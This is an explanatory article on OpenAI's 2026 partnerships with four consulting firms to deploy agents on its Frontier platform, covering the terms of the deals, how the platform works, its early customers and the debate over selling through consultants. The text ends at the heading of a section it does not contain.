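# OpenAI's 2026 partnerships with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini

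## Why OpenAI turned to consulting firms

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced multi-year agreements with the consulting firms McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Accenture and Capgemini. Under the agreements, which OpenAI calls Frontier Alliances, the firms help large companies put OpenAI's AI agents into everyday use on Frontier, a software platform OpenAI launched on 5 February.

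Many readers learned of the consulting deals from a Reuters story of 4 March about OpenAI's revenue, which the Irish broadcaster RTÉ carried as *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*. Only the revenue figure was new, but the story mentions the deals in a single undated sentence that is easy to mistake for a fresh announcement. That sentence repeats, almost word for word, the opening of the report Reuters published on 23 February.

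### Agents, pilots and the people who install them

An AI agent carries out a task over several steps using software tools, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. OpenAI calls agents in companies "AI coworkers". *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), its announcement of the partnerships, gives the example of an agent that handles a customer's problem from start to finish. The agent looks up the customer in the company's records, checks the relevant policies, files the update, and passes the case to a human only when necessary. Even with a better model, the company would still have to give the agent access to live customer records and permission to change them, and make someone responsible for its mistakes.

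Most of the argument about the alliances depends on the difference between a pilot and a deployment. A pilot is a limited trial of a technology before deployment, which means putting it into normal use with real data, real users and someone responsible for it. The complaints agent might do well in a pilot on a few hundred old cases, with an employee reading every answer, and still be far from ready for deployment. In its statement on the alliance, McKinsey cited its own research, in which 62% of organisations were experimenting with AI agents but only 23% were scaling one anywhere in the business. McKinsey earns money by closing that gap, so it is not a neutral source on its size. But many businesses had also told Reuters that they ran into problems at scale that models alone did not solve.

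McKinsey and BCG are strategy consultancies, which advise leaders on what to do and how to organise it. Accenture and Capgemini are systems integrators, which connect and run clients' software and data systems. Kahn (2026) made the same distinction in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini*, and so did Colleen Kapase, who leads OpenAI's partner programme, when she spoke to Haranas (2026) for *OpenAI Seeks 'Both Large And Small' Partners*. In practice the two kinds of work overlap. BCG has a unit of nearly 3,000 technologists and designers who build software, and Accenture and Capgemini also advise on strategy.

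The consultants were to work beside OpenAI's forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's organisation to build its system. Zhao Ying (赵颖) describes one such job in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立"FDE公司"*, a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal story from July 2026. The Spanish bank BBVA had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer showed the bank's staff a different design, in which some agents check the output of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. The figures amount to a customer's testimonial, because they come from a BBVA manager and BBVA is a founding partner of OpenAI's own services company. The example still gives an idea of what these engineers are for, since the bank already had access to the model but didn't know how to build with it.

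### OpenAI's business customers in early 2026

Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, for example the latest month times twelve. It is not revenue that a company has earned over a year, and for a company growing quickly it will be the larger of the two numbers. The Information, whose reporting lay behind the March story, put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $25 billion in February 2026, citing a person familiar with the figure. Divided by twelve, that is about $2.1 billion a month. At the end of 2025 the figure had been $21.4 billion, or about $1.8 billion a month, which makes the increase 17% in two months. (Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had recently passed $19 billion.)

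The Frontier Alliances cannot have caused any of this growth, although the March story presented the two together. OpenAI announced the agreements five days before the end of February, when only a limited set of customers could use Frontier.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told CNBC in January that businesses brought in about 40% of revenue and that she expected their share to approach 50% by the end of the year, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI signs Frontier Alliances with four major consultancies*. Of $25 billion in annualized revenue, that is roughly $10 billion from businesses, against $15 billion from consumers. Business revenue would have had to grow by half to draw level even if consumer revenue had stayed flat, and OpenAI intended to grow consumer revenue too. Dresser (2026), in *The next phase of enterprise AI*, repeated the aim in April, when the business share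 was a little above 40%. In August Friar told shareholders that business revenue had already overtaken consumer revenue, according to TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*, which quoted her as saying, "We entered the year at 60-40".

In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) already counted more than one million business customers, including Walmart, Morgan Stanley, Target and Lowe's. *OpenAI appoints Dali Rajic as Chief Revenue Officer* (Tarre, 2026) reported more than two million by August 2026, twice as many as a year before. OpenAI did not break down its December total by customer size or type of use, so the total does not show how many of these companies ran agents in their main operations and how many had only bought ChatGPT for their staff.

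OpenAI gave the December count when it announced on 9 December 2025 that Denise Dresser, then chief executive of the workplace messaging company Slack, would become its chief revenue officer. She was the first person to hold the post, and she joined a company with losses in the billions, according to Fortune's *Slack CEO leaves Salesforce to become OpenAI's first revenue chief* (2025). Before Slack she had spent more than a decade at its parent, Salesforce, where she led sales teams for some of the largest customers. That experience may matter because Salesforce, like other business software vendors, has long relied on systems integrators to market and install its products, as Kahn pointed out, and OpenAI was about to sign firms of the same kind. In August 2026 OpenAI replaced her with Dali Rajic, previously president of the cybersecurity company Wiz, in what Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs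 in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described as a wider change of leadership before an expected stock market listing.

### Why consultants

OpenAI's stated reason was that its models could do more than customers were using them for. In January, Friar wrote that the priority for 2026 was to close the gap between what AI makes possible and what people and companies do with it day to day, as quoted in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI finance chief says 2026 will be about "practical adoption"* (2026). In its February announcement, OpenAI wrote that the limiting factor for companies "isn't model intelligence, it's how agents are built and run in their organizations." This explanation is convenient for a company that sells models, since it attributes disappointing results to something other than the models. But if OpenAI believes this, it also has to find people to build and run the agents.

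OpenAI did not have enough engineers to work directly with its customers. They work with each customer for months to years, in teams of one to five, according to the head of the programme, whom Zhao cites. The group has more than a hundred people, according to the same account. A hundred engineers in teams of that size can serve roughly 20 to 100 customers at a time, and OpenAI had a million. Most will never need an engineer on site, but the large companies that do must still have outnumbered the teams several times over. Accenture alone, by comparison, had about 779,000 employees.

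Dresser told CNBC, as TechInformed reported, that demand was more than any single company could meet, and that the consultancies already had deep relationships with the companies OpenAI needed to reach. Those relationships matter more for sales than for engineering. A bank's board that has taken advice from McKinsey for twenty years will listen to McKinsey on how to reorganise the bank around AI agents, but OpenAI, which had sold nothing before 2020, could not expect the same hearing.

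OpenAI had both financial and competitive reasons to seek more business customers. RTÉ reported that it aimed to spend roughly $600 billion on computing power up to 2030. Spread over five years, that is about $120 billion a year, nearly five times the annualized revenue RTÉ gave for February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been calling sales to businesses a priority for months. Anthropic had gained substantial ground with business customers over the previous year, chiefly with its programming tool Claude Code, which is why Kahn saw Frontier as part of an effort to regain momentum. Anthropic was working with consulting firms too, having expanded an alliance with Deloitte in October 2025 and signed a three-year agreement with Accenture on 9 December, the day OpenAI announced Dresser's appointment.

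### Earlier deals, and what changed in February

OpenAI had by then worked with consulting firms for three years. On 21 February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, Bain & Company (2023) announced a global alliance with OpenAI, with Coca-Cola as the first client. Bain listed uses that were typical of the time: real-time scripts for call-centre staff, advertising copy and images, and analysis of client conversations for financial advisers. In all of these, the AI produced material for a person to use but did not complete the task itself.

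On 29 May 2024, PwC (2024) announced that its US and UK firms would be the first reseller and largest user of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for companies. PwC planned to give it to about 75,000 employees in the United States and 26,000 in Britain, according to The Decoder's *PwC inks deal with OpenAI to become first ChatGPT Enterprise reseller*.

Accenture's deal of 1 December 2025 was much closer to the partnerships that followed. Accenture agreed to equip tens of thousands of its staff with ChatGPT Enterprise and to train more people through OpenAI's certification courses than any other firm (Accenture, 2025). The two companies started a joint programme for clients in industries such as finance, healthcare and retail. OpenAI would supply its working methods and its experience of security and installation, and Accenture would build agents for clients with OpenAI's AgentKit toolkit.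 Accenture would also help design and run some of OpenAI's own office functions.

The February 2026 agreements expanded existing relationships for three of the four firms. BCG (2026) called its agreement a multi-year expansion of a partnership, McKinsey wrote of expanding a collaboration, and Accenture's chief executive spoke of deepening the firm's work with OpenAI. Only Capgemini (2026) presented its agreement as a new partnership. Bain and PwC, the two firms with the oldest announced deals, were not among the four, but Bain stayed close to OpenAI and later invested in OpenAI's services company, according to Bain & Company's *Bain x OpenAI*.

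According to Dresser, earlier work with consultancies had served to sell OpenAI's technology, whereas the new partnerships would help companies build AI into their core work and move beyond isolated experiments. This is only partly convincing, because the ambition was not new. Accenture had promised in December to bring agents into "the core of business", and Bain had written in 2023 of embedding AI in its clients' operations. Accenture's certificates also predated the new partnerships.

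The novelty lies more in the practical arrangements. On the same day, four firms each committed to a dedicated practice group and teams trained on OpenAI's technology. They had one product to install, whereas earlier partners had worked with ChatGPT licences and separate toolkits. OpenAI's engineers would work alongside the consultants on client projects, an arrangement absent from the published terms of the earlier Bain, PwC and Accenture deals. OpenAI also promised the firms a view of its product plans and access to its product and research teams. A firm that has to keep a client's agents running through repeated model changes would find it hard to manage without this support, most of which a reseller doesn't need.

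"We do not want to build a model where we are doing the work," Dresser told Reuters, adding that she wanted customers to become self-sufficient. In May OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, a services company it controls that sends engineers into client firms.

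## What each of the four firms agreed to do

Neither OpenAI nor the consulting firms published their contracts. The public terms come from the announcements of 23 February 2026 and from interviews executives gave around that date. The announcements are promotional, and parts of them follow a template. The statements by McKinsey, BCG and Capgemini (2026) include the same two-sentence quotation from Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, with only the firm's name changed. The contracts may still differ from firm to firm.

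### The common terms

Under the multi-year agreements, each firm was to set up a dedicated practice group, a standing team that sells and carries out one kind of work, and OpenAI would certify the firm's teams on its technology. OpenAI promised the firms technical resources, a view of its product plans, and access to its product and research teams. According to Reuters, OpenAI's forward-deployed engineers would also train staff during client projects. OpenAI gave no end date for the agreements.

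None of these terms requires a firm to bring OpenAI a set number of customers, or OpenAI to supply a set number of engineers. The lack of a commitment on engineers could matter more to a client, because OpenAI's small group of forward-deployed engineers had to serve OpenAI's own customers as well as the four consulting firms.

Kahn wrote that the firms would help sell Frontier as well as install it. OpenAI mentioned only defining strategy, integrating systems, redesigning workflows and scaling deployment. The Stack's *OpenAI goes old school channel to sell AI coworkers to enterprises* agreed with Kahn and called the arrangement an old-fashioned channel approach, meaning that OpenAI would reach customers through outside firms. Companies could also build agents on Frontier without hiring any of the four.

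In February, most of the consulting firms' clients could not yet buy Frontier, the product the firms had signed up to install. OpenAI promised wider access over the following months. In the meantime, the firms could sell ChatGPT Enterprise, which was also part of the offer.

### McKinsey and BCG

OpenAI gave McKinsey and BCG, the two strategy consultancies, the work that begins with a company's leaders: deciding where to start with AI agents, changing the company's operating model, and getting employees to use the agents. An operating model is how a company divides tasks, decisions and responsibility. If an agent settles most customer complaints, for example, someone has to decide which cases still go to an employee, who may approve a large refund, and what the complaints department does with the time it saves.

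McKinsey planned to work through QuantumBlack, its AI arm, which would supply teams of business and technical staff along with ready-made tools, some for a single industry and some for use in any. These teams would work with OpenAI and the client to pick the most valuable uses for agents, build the agents, put them into normal operation and redesign the work around them. *McKinsey & Company*, the firm's entry in OpenAI's partner directory, also lists building and deploying agents among its services.

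McKinsey also said the alliance aims to take a client from ranking its possible uses of AI to a secure deployment "in weeks, not months", though it did not guarantee this. The target probably applies to a single agent rather than the reorganisation of a company, since OpenAI's own engineers stay with a customer for months to years.

In return, McKinsey also promised OpenAI that QuantumBlack's teams would create a "tight feedback loop" between client projects and OpenAI, to speed up OpenAI's research and product development. This would let OpenAI learn where agents fail inside large companies without placing its own engineers in each one. McKinsey did not say in its statement how much of a client's own information would also reach OpenAI.

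BCG's statement is less specific. The firm promised joint teams with OpenAI that would cover strategy, reorganisation and the workflows of particular industries. BCG X, its software and design unit, would do the building. BCG's partnership page lists health care, financial services, insurance, cars, retail and the public sector as industries for these teams.

In July, BCG (2026) gave examples of the work. It described redesigning the jobs of commercial and corporate bankers at a global bank, and replacing manual sales quotes with a largely automated process at a maker of computers and printers. A third project was to speed up the use of AI across a life sciences company. BCG did not name the clients or give results, so the examples mainly show the type of work. The sales project shows how far a strategy consultancy's role can extend, since an automated quoting process has to run every day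 on live prices and customer data.

### Accenture and Capgemini

Besides advising on strategy, Accenture and Capgemini would connect Frontier to the systems and data that clients already use. An agent that handles complaints, for example, may need customer records from one system, refund rules from another and case files from a third. An integrator builds those connections, limits what the agent can see and change, and repairs the connections when a system changes.

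OpenAI gave Accenture the broadest role of the four. It covers initial strategy, modernising clients' data systems, deployment, change management and long-term operation. Much of this continued the two companies' December 2025 agreement, in which Accenture named customer service, supply chains, finance and human resources as areas for joint products. Accenture also called OpenAI "one of" its primary AI partners in that agreement, which allowed for others.

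By February, Accenture had begun to equip tens of thousands of employees with ChatGPT Enterprise, somewhere between 3% and 13% of its workforce. That figure counts users of the product and doesn't show how many of them can build or install agents for a client. Accenture also promised to lead in OpenAI certifications, but neither company gave a number.

Accenture's Japanese business described such work more fully in July 2026, when it announced an expansion of the partnership in Japan. According to クラウド Watch's *アクセンチュア、OpenAIとの国内における協業を拡充、AIエージェントを軸とした業務モデルの実現を支援* (2026), Accenture intends to rebuild work that crosses departments around AI agents, redesign the departments' roles, then run the new arrangement and keep improving it. In February, OpenAI had described redesigning departments as the speciality of McKinsey and BCG.

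Capgemini gave the most detail about a new unit. It said it would set up an "OpenAI Enterprise Frontier delivery function", staffed with OpenAI-certified AI specialists from across the firm, who would work beside OpenAI's engineers. The unit is meant to move clients from trials to normal operation across their divisions and countries, with the same quality and controls everywhere. The two companies would also develop products for particular industries, such as consumer goods and retail, financial services, life sciences, and energy and utilities. Capgemini, which had more than 420,000 employees at the time, did not say how many would join the unit or when it would open.

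| Firm | Unit named for the work | Main tasks | Particular to this firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | QuantumBlack | Choosing uses, reorganising work, building agents | Target of "weeks, not months"; feedback to OpenAI |
| BCG | BCG X | Strategy, reorganisation, building agents | Integrated teams with OpenAI |
| Accenture | None | Strategy, data systems, deployment, long-term operation | Tens of thousands of staff with ChatGPT Enterprise |
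| Capgemini | New Frontier delivery unit | Strategy, connecting systems, processes for running agents | Industry products developed with OpenAI |

OpenAI did not announce any division of industries or countries among the firms. BCG, Accenture and Capgemini all named financial services and retail in their statements about working with OpenAI, and McKinsey offers services in every sector. A bank that wants to use Frontier could therefore receive competing offers from all four. It could also hire one firm to plan the reorganisation and another to connect the software, although all four claim to do at least some of both.

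### What OpenAI and the firms did not disclose

OpenAI declined to share financial details, according to Parameter's *OpenAI signs multiyear deals with top consulting firms to scale enterprise AI*, so outsiders do not know whether the firms earn a commission on the software, whether they pay for their own training, or who pays for OpenAI's engineers' time. The commission matters to clients because a consultancy that earns one on Frontier gains by recommending it, while one that charges only for its own work earns more from a longer project, whichever supplier the client picks.

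Later, in June, OpenAI (2026) announced $150 million for the OpenAI Partner Network, a separate, general programme for consultancies and resellers. OpenAI did not say how much of that money, if any, would go to the four firms.

The February announcements contain no minimum sales requirement either. In its Partner Network, OpenAI ranks partners in three tiers, based partly on sales, and BCG reached the highest tier in July. BCG had presumably sold enough by then to qualify, but OpenAI described the requirement only as "a high bar".

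The lack of staffing numbers is more surprising, because consulting firms often advertise them. When Accenture signed its agreement with Anthropic in December 2025, it said about 30,000 employees would be trained, TechInformed reported. Cognizant, an IT services company outside the Frontier Alliances, set up a group of more than 25,000 people in October 2026 to bring ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex to clients, according to Rediff's *Cognizant Forms OpenAI Frontier Capability Group With 25,000 Professionals* (2026). Such totals can include people who have taken a short course and spend most of their time on other work, but they still give a client some idea of scale, which the term "dedicated practice group" alone does not.

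OpenAI has published a target of 300,000 certified consultants across all its partners by the end of 2026, but no targets for individual firms. The total equals a quarter of the combined workforce of Accenture and Capgemini, which suggests many certificates will go to people who do not specialise in OpenAI's products.

The announcements also do not specify who is liable when an agent fails. If the complaints agent refunded the wrong customers, the fault could lie in OpenAI's model, in Frontier, in a connection that Capgemini built, or in the client's own refund rules. Companies usually settle liability in the contract for each project, so its absence from a press release is normal. But OpenAI's certification of a consultant does not necessarily mean that OpenAI will take responsibility for that consultant's work. Capgemini and OpenAI also did not say who would own the industry products they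 planned to develop together.

### No exclusivity

Neither OpenAI nor any of the firms announced an exclusive agreement, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI allies with 4 big consulting giants* (2026) reported that none of the four worked exclusively with OpenAI. According to Quinn's *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI*, all four had made earlier deals with OpenAI's rivals, which include Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral.

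Some of these relationships were years old. BCG had been arranging trials of Anthropic's Claude models for its clients since September 2023 (BCG, 2023). McKinsey listed 19 AI partners, including Anthropic, Mistral and the Canadian firm Cohere, and its February statement presented the alliance with OpenAI as an addition to an "open ecosystem". Accenture had its agreement with Anthropic. Capgemini had announced in April 2025 that it would build agents with Google Cloud to handle customers' requests by phone, on the web and on social media (Capgemini, 2025). OpenAI later used a similar example to explain what an AI coworker does.

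The firms kept making such deals after February. In April 2026, McKinsey started a joint group with Google Cloud, and BCG expanded its own Google partnership (Google Cloud, 2026). On 23 April, Capgemini (2026) said it would set up a dedicated unit for Google's AI products, whose engineers would work inside client companies alongside Google's forward-deployed engineers. Capgemini had promised OpenAI a very similar unit in February. A "dedicated" team therefore concentrates on a single supplier, while the firm remains free to serve that supplier's competitors.

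OpenAI also remained free to work with other consulting firms. PwC and Bain joined the Partner Network, as Haranas reported in June. Some reposted news reports wrongly name Deloitte, PwC and EY as the partners in the February agreements. OpenAI began a trial in which qualified consultants work more closely with its forward-deployed engineers, and it opened the trial to "a set of founding partners", not only to the four firms.

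## Frontier, the software the consultants install

Frontier connects AI agents to a company's existing systems, such as its customer database, payment software and document stores, without replacing them. It gives the agents a shared way to access those systems, a place to run, and controls on what they may do.

The four firms could already sell ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI pitched it in 2023 purely as a tool for employees, according to Goldman's *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises* (2026), whereas Frontier's agents log into applications and carry out tasks with little human guidance. An employee with ChatGPT Enterprise might ask it to draft a reply to a complaint, then look up the order and issue the refund herself. A Frontier agent would do all of this, and she would see only the cases it could not settle.

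### The four parts

OpenAI (2026) described four parts of Frontier in its launch announcement. The first, business context, links data stores, customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications, so that all agents work from the same information. OpenAI calls it "a semantic layer for the enterprise". With it, an agent can tell when a "payer" in the billing system and a "recipient" in the delivery system are the same person. Without it, developers have to connect each new agent to each system separately, and OpenAI blames the resulting lack of context for the failure of many agent applications.

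The second part is the environment in which agents run code, handle files and use other software. It can run on the company's own machines, in its cloud or on OpenAI's servers. Agents also store memories of past tasks for later use. Employees create an agent in a chat box, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Frontier agent management platform and new GPT-5.3-Codex model* (2026). They describe the task in ordinary language, connect the applications the agent needs, and can add "skills", extensions for specific multistep jobs.

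Evaluation tools show how well the agents work. VentureBeat reported that managers get dashboards of success rates, accuracy and response times, along with a log of every task an agent completes. The log for a support conversation might include scores for politeness and accuracy.

Finally, each agent has its own identity with explicit permissions, like an employee's account, so a company can trace a change in its records to one agent and withdraw that agent's access without affecting the others. Ellen Boehm, who works on AI identity at the security company Keyfactor, told VentureBeat that companies would still need to focus their agents on security.

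### Agents from other suppliers

A company can use Frontier with agents it built itself and agents from OpenAI or other suppliers. OpenAI promised that customers could keep the agents they already used because Frontier relies on open standards, though it did not name them in its announcement. It also signed up six young AI companies as "Frontier Partners", including Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Sierra and Decagon, which make customer-service agents.

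Goldman reported that Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters "we're not going to build everything ourselves". That openness matters to the consulting firms because their clients often use several suppliers. But stopping an agent halfway through a task is harder than sharing data with it when it runs on another supplier's servers, and OpenAI did not explain how far Frontier can control such an agent.

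### A customer complaint, step by step

OpenAI's February announcement had one sentence about its example of an AI coworker, an agent that handles a customer's problem from start to finish. OpenAI later described the preparation such an agent needs in more detail for Presence, a separate product for this kind of work. An agent on Frontier would need much the same preparation, since it has to do the same things.

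Before an online shop builds an agent to handle complaints from customers who were charged twice for one order, it has to decide whether complaints are a good place to start, what result it expects, and which manager will be responsible for the agent. McKinsey or BCG would typically lead this discussion.

The agent first uses the business context to look up the customer's account, the order and both payments, which may be in three different systems. An integrator such as Accenture or Capgemini has to connect these systems beforehand and deal with mismatches between them, such as a customer who has used two email addresses. Only the shop's staff can say which system is right when their records conflict.

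Next, the agent checks the case against the refund policy. The software can retrieve a written policy, but if the policy tells staff to use their judgement, someone has to turn it into definite rules the agent can follow. For example, the agent may refund a double charge of up to €100 but needs approval for anything larger. A strategy consultancy could work out these rules with the shop's lawyers and complaints staff, and an integrator or an OpenAI engineer would then put them into the system. OpenAI warned that a Presence agent "does not become production-ready simply by ingesting documents."

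The agent then issues the refund and updates the customer's record. These are its first actions that can do damage, because until now it has only read data. It acts through Frontier's execution environment, within the permissions attached to its identity. The integrator would let it refund a payment but not change a customer's bank details, and the shop's security staff would approve those limits. The integrator also has to make sure that if the refund goes through but the update fails, the agent doesn't pay the customer again when it retries.

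If the customer disputes the outcome, or the refund is above the limit, the agent passes the case to an employee. The shop must decide in advance who receives these cases and how quickly they must respond. Its complaints staff will then deal mostly with difficult customers, which may call for different training and fewer or more senior people. Redesigning their jobs is again work for a strategy consultancy. Even a successful agent leaves some cases to people. OpenAI (2026) reports that the agent on its own English-language phone support line, which runs on Presence, resolves 75% of issues without human help.

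Evaluation covers all of these steps. The integrator would test the agent on simulated complaints, including unusual ones, then release it gradually and watch the results. The shop has to define success first, because if it counts every closed complaint as a success, an agent that wrongly refuses refunds and closes the cases will score well on the dashboard.

### The first customers

OpenAI said HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber were among the first companies to adopt Frontier. It added that dozens of existing customers, including BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile, had "piloted Frontier's approach", which may mean that they built agents in a similar way before the platform existed. Other companies had to wait for access. The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with major consulting firms to push Frontier agent platform* noted that details of the platform were still scarce when OpenAI announced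 the consulting agreements later that month.

In the launch announcement, OpenAI also reported that agents had cut a manufacturer's production planning from six weeks to one day and helped an energy producer raise output by up to 5%, worth more than $1 billion in extra revenue. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026), a technology company also said it was saving 1,500 hours a month in product development. OpenAI presented the manufacturing and energy results as work from "the past few years", so they are evidence for its agents and engineers in general, not for the newly launched platform.

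HP is the best-documented customer. It began testing Frontier in February, and on 28 June OpenAI (2026) announced that HP would expand its use across the company. According to CIO Dive, the two companies said HP would be one of the first businesses to adopt the platform at scale. The announcement came almost five months after launch, so few if any companies can have been using Frontier widely before the summer.

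OpenAI reported good results from HP's pilots. One engineer worked through 122 proposed code changes across 43 projects in a matter of weeks, and HP's security teams saved an estimated 82 hours a week. But OpenAI credited the first result to its models and the second to ChatGPT, and Frontier's own contribution was mostly still to come. HP planned to use Frontier to keep track of its agents, control what they could do, and offer a more consistent service to customers and to the more than 100,000 resellers and other partners on its online portal. *HP Taps OpenAI Frontier to Scale Enterprise AI Across Customer Experience* (Willing, 2026) likewise described plans for customer service but no results.

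OpenAI did not mention a consulting firm in its account of HP. HP would fit BCG's description of a client that makes computers and printers, but BCG has not named the client.

### The version for Amazon's cloud

On 27 February, four days after the consulting agreements, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in it and that Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier. According to VentureBeat, Frontier would run on Microsoft's cloud if customers bought it directly from OpenAI, and on AWS if they bought it there. Google Cloud, a partner of McKinsey, BCG and Capgemini, therefore cannot sell Frontier, although OpenAI has promised that the platform will work with data in several clouds.

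OpenAI and AWS also agreed to build a Stateful Runtime Environment, software that keeps track of an agent's work from one step to the next. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) explained that developers otherwise have to write their own software to store the history, run the tools, handle errors and restart interrupted tasks. The environment should help prevent mistakes like the double refund in the complaint example, and OpenAI listed customer support across several systems among its uses.

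OpenAI expected to launch the runtime within a few months. On 28 April, OpenAI (2026) released Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents to a limited group of AWS customers. Its functions match those of the promised runtime, so it is probably the same product renamed, although the announcement did not say so. Frontier was not among the products released on AWS that day. OpenAI's models and Codex became more widely available in June, according to Amazon (2026). On 1 December, OpenAI (2026) still described Managed Agents as being in public preview, a test version open to customers.

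Managed Agents overlaps with Frontier. Managed Agents keeps an agent's context between steps and gives each agent its own AWS identity and permissions, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI*. A company that keeps most of its data on AWS could build the complaint agent with Managed Agents, without buying Frontier. It is unclear whether AWS customers can already buy Frontier.

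### Frontier in December 2026

OpenAI has not renamed Frontier. On its product page in November, OpenAI described the same four parts as in February. The main change was that the forward-deployed engineers now came from the OpenAI Deployment Company.

General availability is harder to establish, because OpenAI did not state on the November page whether any company could now buy Frontier. It also listed no price, and Business Today (2026) reported that it had not disclosed one at launch. OpenAI publishes prices for its models, so a client can estimate what an agent's use of a model will cost, but it has to ask OpenAI for the price of the platform. OpenAI has also not published how many customers Frontier has or how much revenue they bring in, which makes it hard to judge how much work the platform has brought the consulting firms.

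In April, Dresser set out a plan for two main products. Frontier would govern all of a company's agents, while employees would work in a "superapp" that combined ChatGPT, Codex and agents that browse the web. OpenAI has kept the two products separate, but ChatGPT now does more of what once distinguished Frontier. In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work. *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Work, an agentic tool for automating business workflows* (Wheatley, 2026) described it in much the same terms as reporters had used for Frontier. By November ChatGPT Enterprise included ChatGPT Work, Codex and personal agents called dots, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*.

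| Product | Main purpose | Who sets it up | Availability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Running and supervising a company's agents | The client, with OpenAI's engineers or consultants | Unclear; no public price |
| Presence | Agents for customer service and other high-volume work | OpenAI's engineers and selected partners | Limited; price set for each customer |
| Bedrock Managed Agents | Building agents inside AWS | The client's developers | Public preview |
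| ChatGPT Enterprise | AI tools and agents for employees | The client | On sale |

Presence competes most directly with Frontier on work like the complaint example. It can verify a caller, look up the account, apply the company's policy and take an approved action, which is almost exactly what OpenAI had said a Frontier agent would do. OpenAI did not say in its July announcement whether Presence runs on Frontier or replaces it for this kind of work. It said that "select global systems integrators" would help install Presence, but did not name them. Accenture and Capgemini are obvious candidates, but membership in the Frontier Alliances does not guarantee them the work.

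## The arguments for and against selling through consultants

Companies can build agents on Frontier themselves, and OpenAI has its own engineers to help them. A company that also pays a consulting firm must expect the firm to do something that neither OpenAI nor the company's own staff can. OpenAI and the four firms say there is plenty of such work. Some critics say consultants do it slowly and expensively, and others say good software spreads without consultants.

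### OpenAI's case

OpenAI claims that its models can already do much more than companies ask of them. In April 2026 Dresser called this a "capability overhang". According to Fisher (2026), in *OpenAI Frontier Promises AI Coworkers. Can Your Enterprise Deliver?*, OpenAI had called much the same thing the "AI opportunity gap" at Frontier's launch in February, and warned that the leading companies were quickly pulling away from the rest. OpenAI was releasing something new roughly every three days, and few large companies can change how they work at that pace. On this view, a better model does little for a company that has yet to make use of the previous one.

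When OpenAI announced the alliances, it said that besides the platform, companies need agreement among their leaders, redesigned workflows, connections between systems and data, and change management (getting staff to adopt a new way of working). Dresser told Reuters that "siloed" uses of AI, each confined to one part of a company, do not deliver the value companies want. For example, an online shop's AI agent for complaints might refund double charges quickly, but the charges come from a fault in the payments department. Only someone with authority over both departments can make sure the fault gets fixed. McKinsey or BCG would probably meet that person, while a software supplier that deals with the complaints manager may never do so.

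OpenAI also had too few engineers to do this work alone, with only about 70 in March 2026, according to Fortune's *Is AI the end of consulting?*. Kahn noted that the consultants would bring industry knowledge that OpenAI lacked in-house. In late 2025, the research firm Omdia described a "strategic opportunity" for partners who could take companies past the pilot stage, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's big enterprise push needs systems integrators*.

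In answer to companies that feared becoming dependent on consultants, Dresser told Reuters that she expected clients to work with the firms over time and "then become self-sufficient on their own". But she gave no timetable and no test for self-sufficiency. Accenture's role in the alliance includes running clients' systems over the long term, which a self-sufficient client would not need. By April Dresser was also describing OpenAI itself as "a deployment company".

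These statements are compatible if clients learn to run their first agents on their own and hire help only for the next ones. They would then be independent of the consultants but would still pay OpenAI for Frontier and the models.

### The consulting firms' case

BCG's chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, said in OpenAI's announcement that "AI alone does not drive transformation." He argued that a company has to tie AI to its strategy, build it into redesigned processes, and change its incentives and culture to match. Incentives are the hardest of these for a software supplier to address. A complaints manager whose budget depends on the size of her team has little reason to make an AI agent succeed, and her staff have little reason to correct its mistakes if they expect it to replace them. Neither better software nor an engineer who reports to that manager will change these incentives,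 but the chief executive could, and chief executives are the people who hire BCG and McKinsey.

McKinsey's managing partner, Bob Sternfels, similarly argued that chief executives "must rewire their businesses" to get value from agents. McKinsey added that companies want "value assurance", meaning evidence that a deployment improves profits, because it gives them the credibility to invest in the next one. BCG blamed failed attempts to scale AI on fragmented tools, one-off connections between systems, and a lack of controls and change management. Sylvain Duranton, who leads BCG X, said agents change how work gets done "only if" companies engineer, deploy and adopt them at scale.

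The two systems integrators put more weight on execution. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said that transformation "requires more than great models" and listed technology, data, security and change management. Accenture's chief AI and data officer, Lan Guan, praised the alliances as a model for how product, consulting and strategy firms can work together, according to CIO Insider's *OpenAI Lands Deals With Consulting Giants in Enterprise Push* (2026). Capgemini's Aiman Ezzat spoke mostly about his own firm, saying the partnership put it "at the cutting edge of what's possible".

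Each firm's account of what AI needs closely matches what the firm sells. The accounts may still be right, since a firm that has spent decades reorganising companies is likely to know why reorganisation matters.

All four firms also point to their knowledge of clients' industries. A consultancy that has worked for a dozen banks knows how banks divide responsibilities and which controls their regulators expect, and it can apply at one bank what it learned at another. Some clients see this as a drawback. Oliver Dörler, head of AI at the German lender Commerzbank, said his bank often found that consultants "learn more from us than we learn from them", according to *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. A bank that is ahead of its competitors has good reason not to teach consultants who will go on to advise those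 competitors.

### The case against consultants

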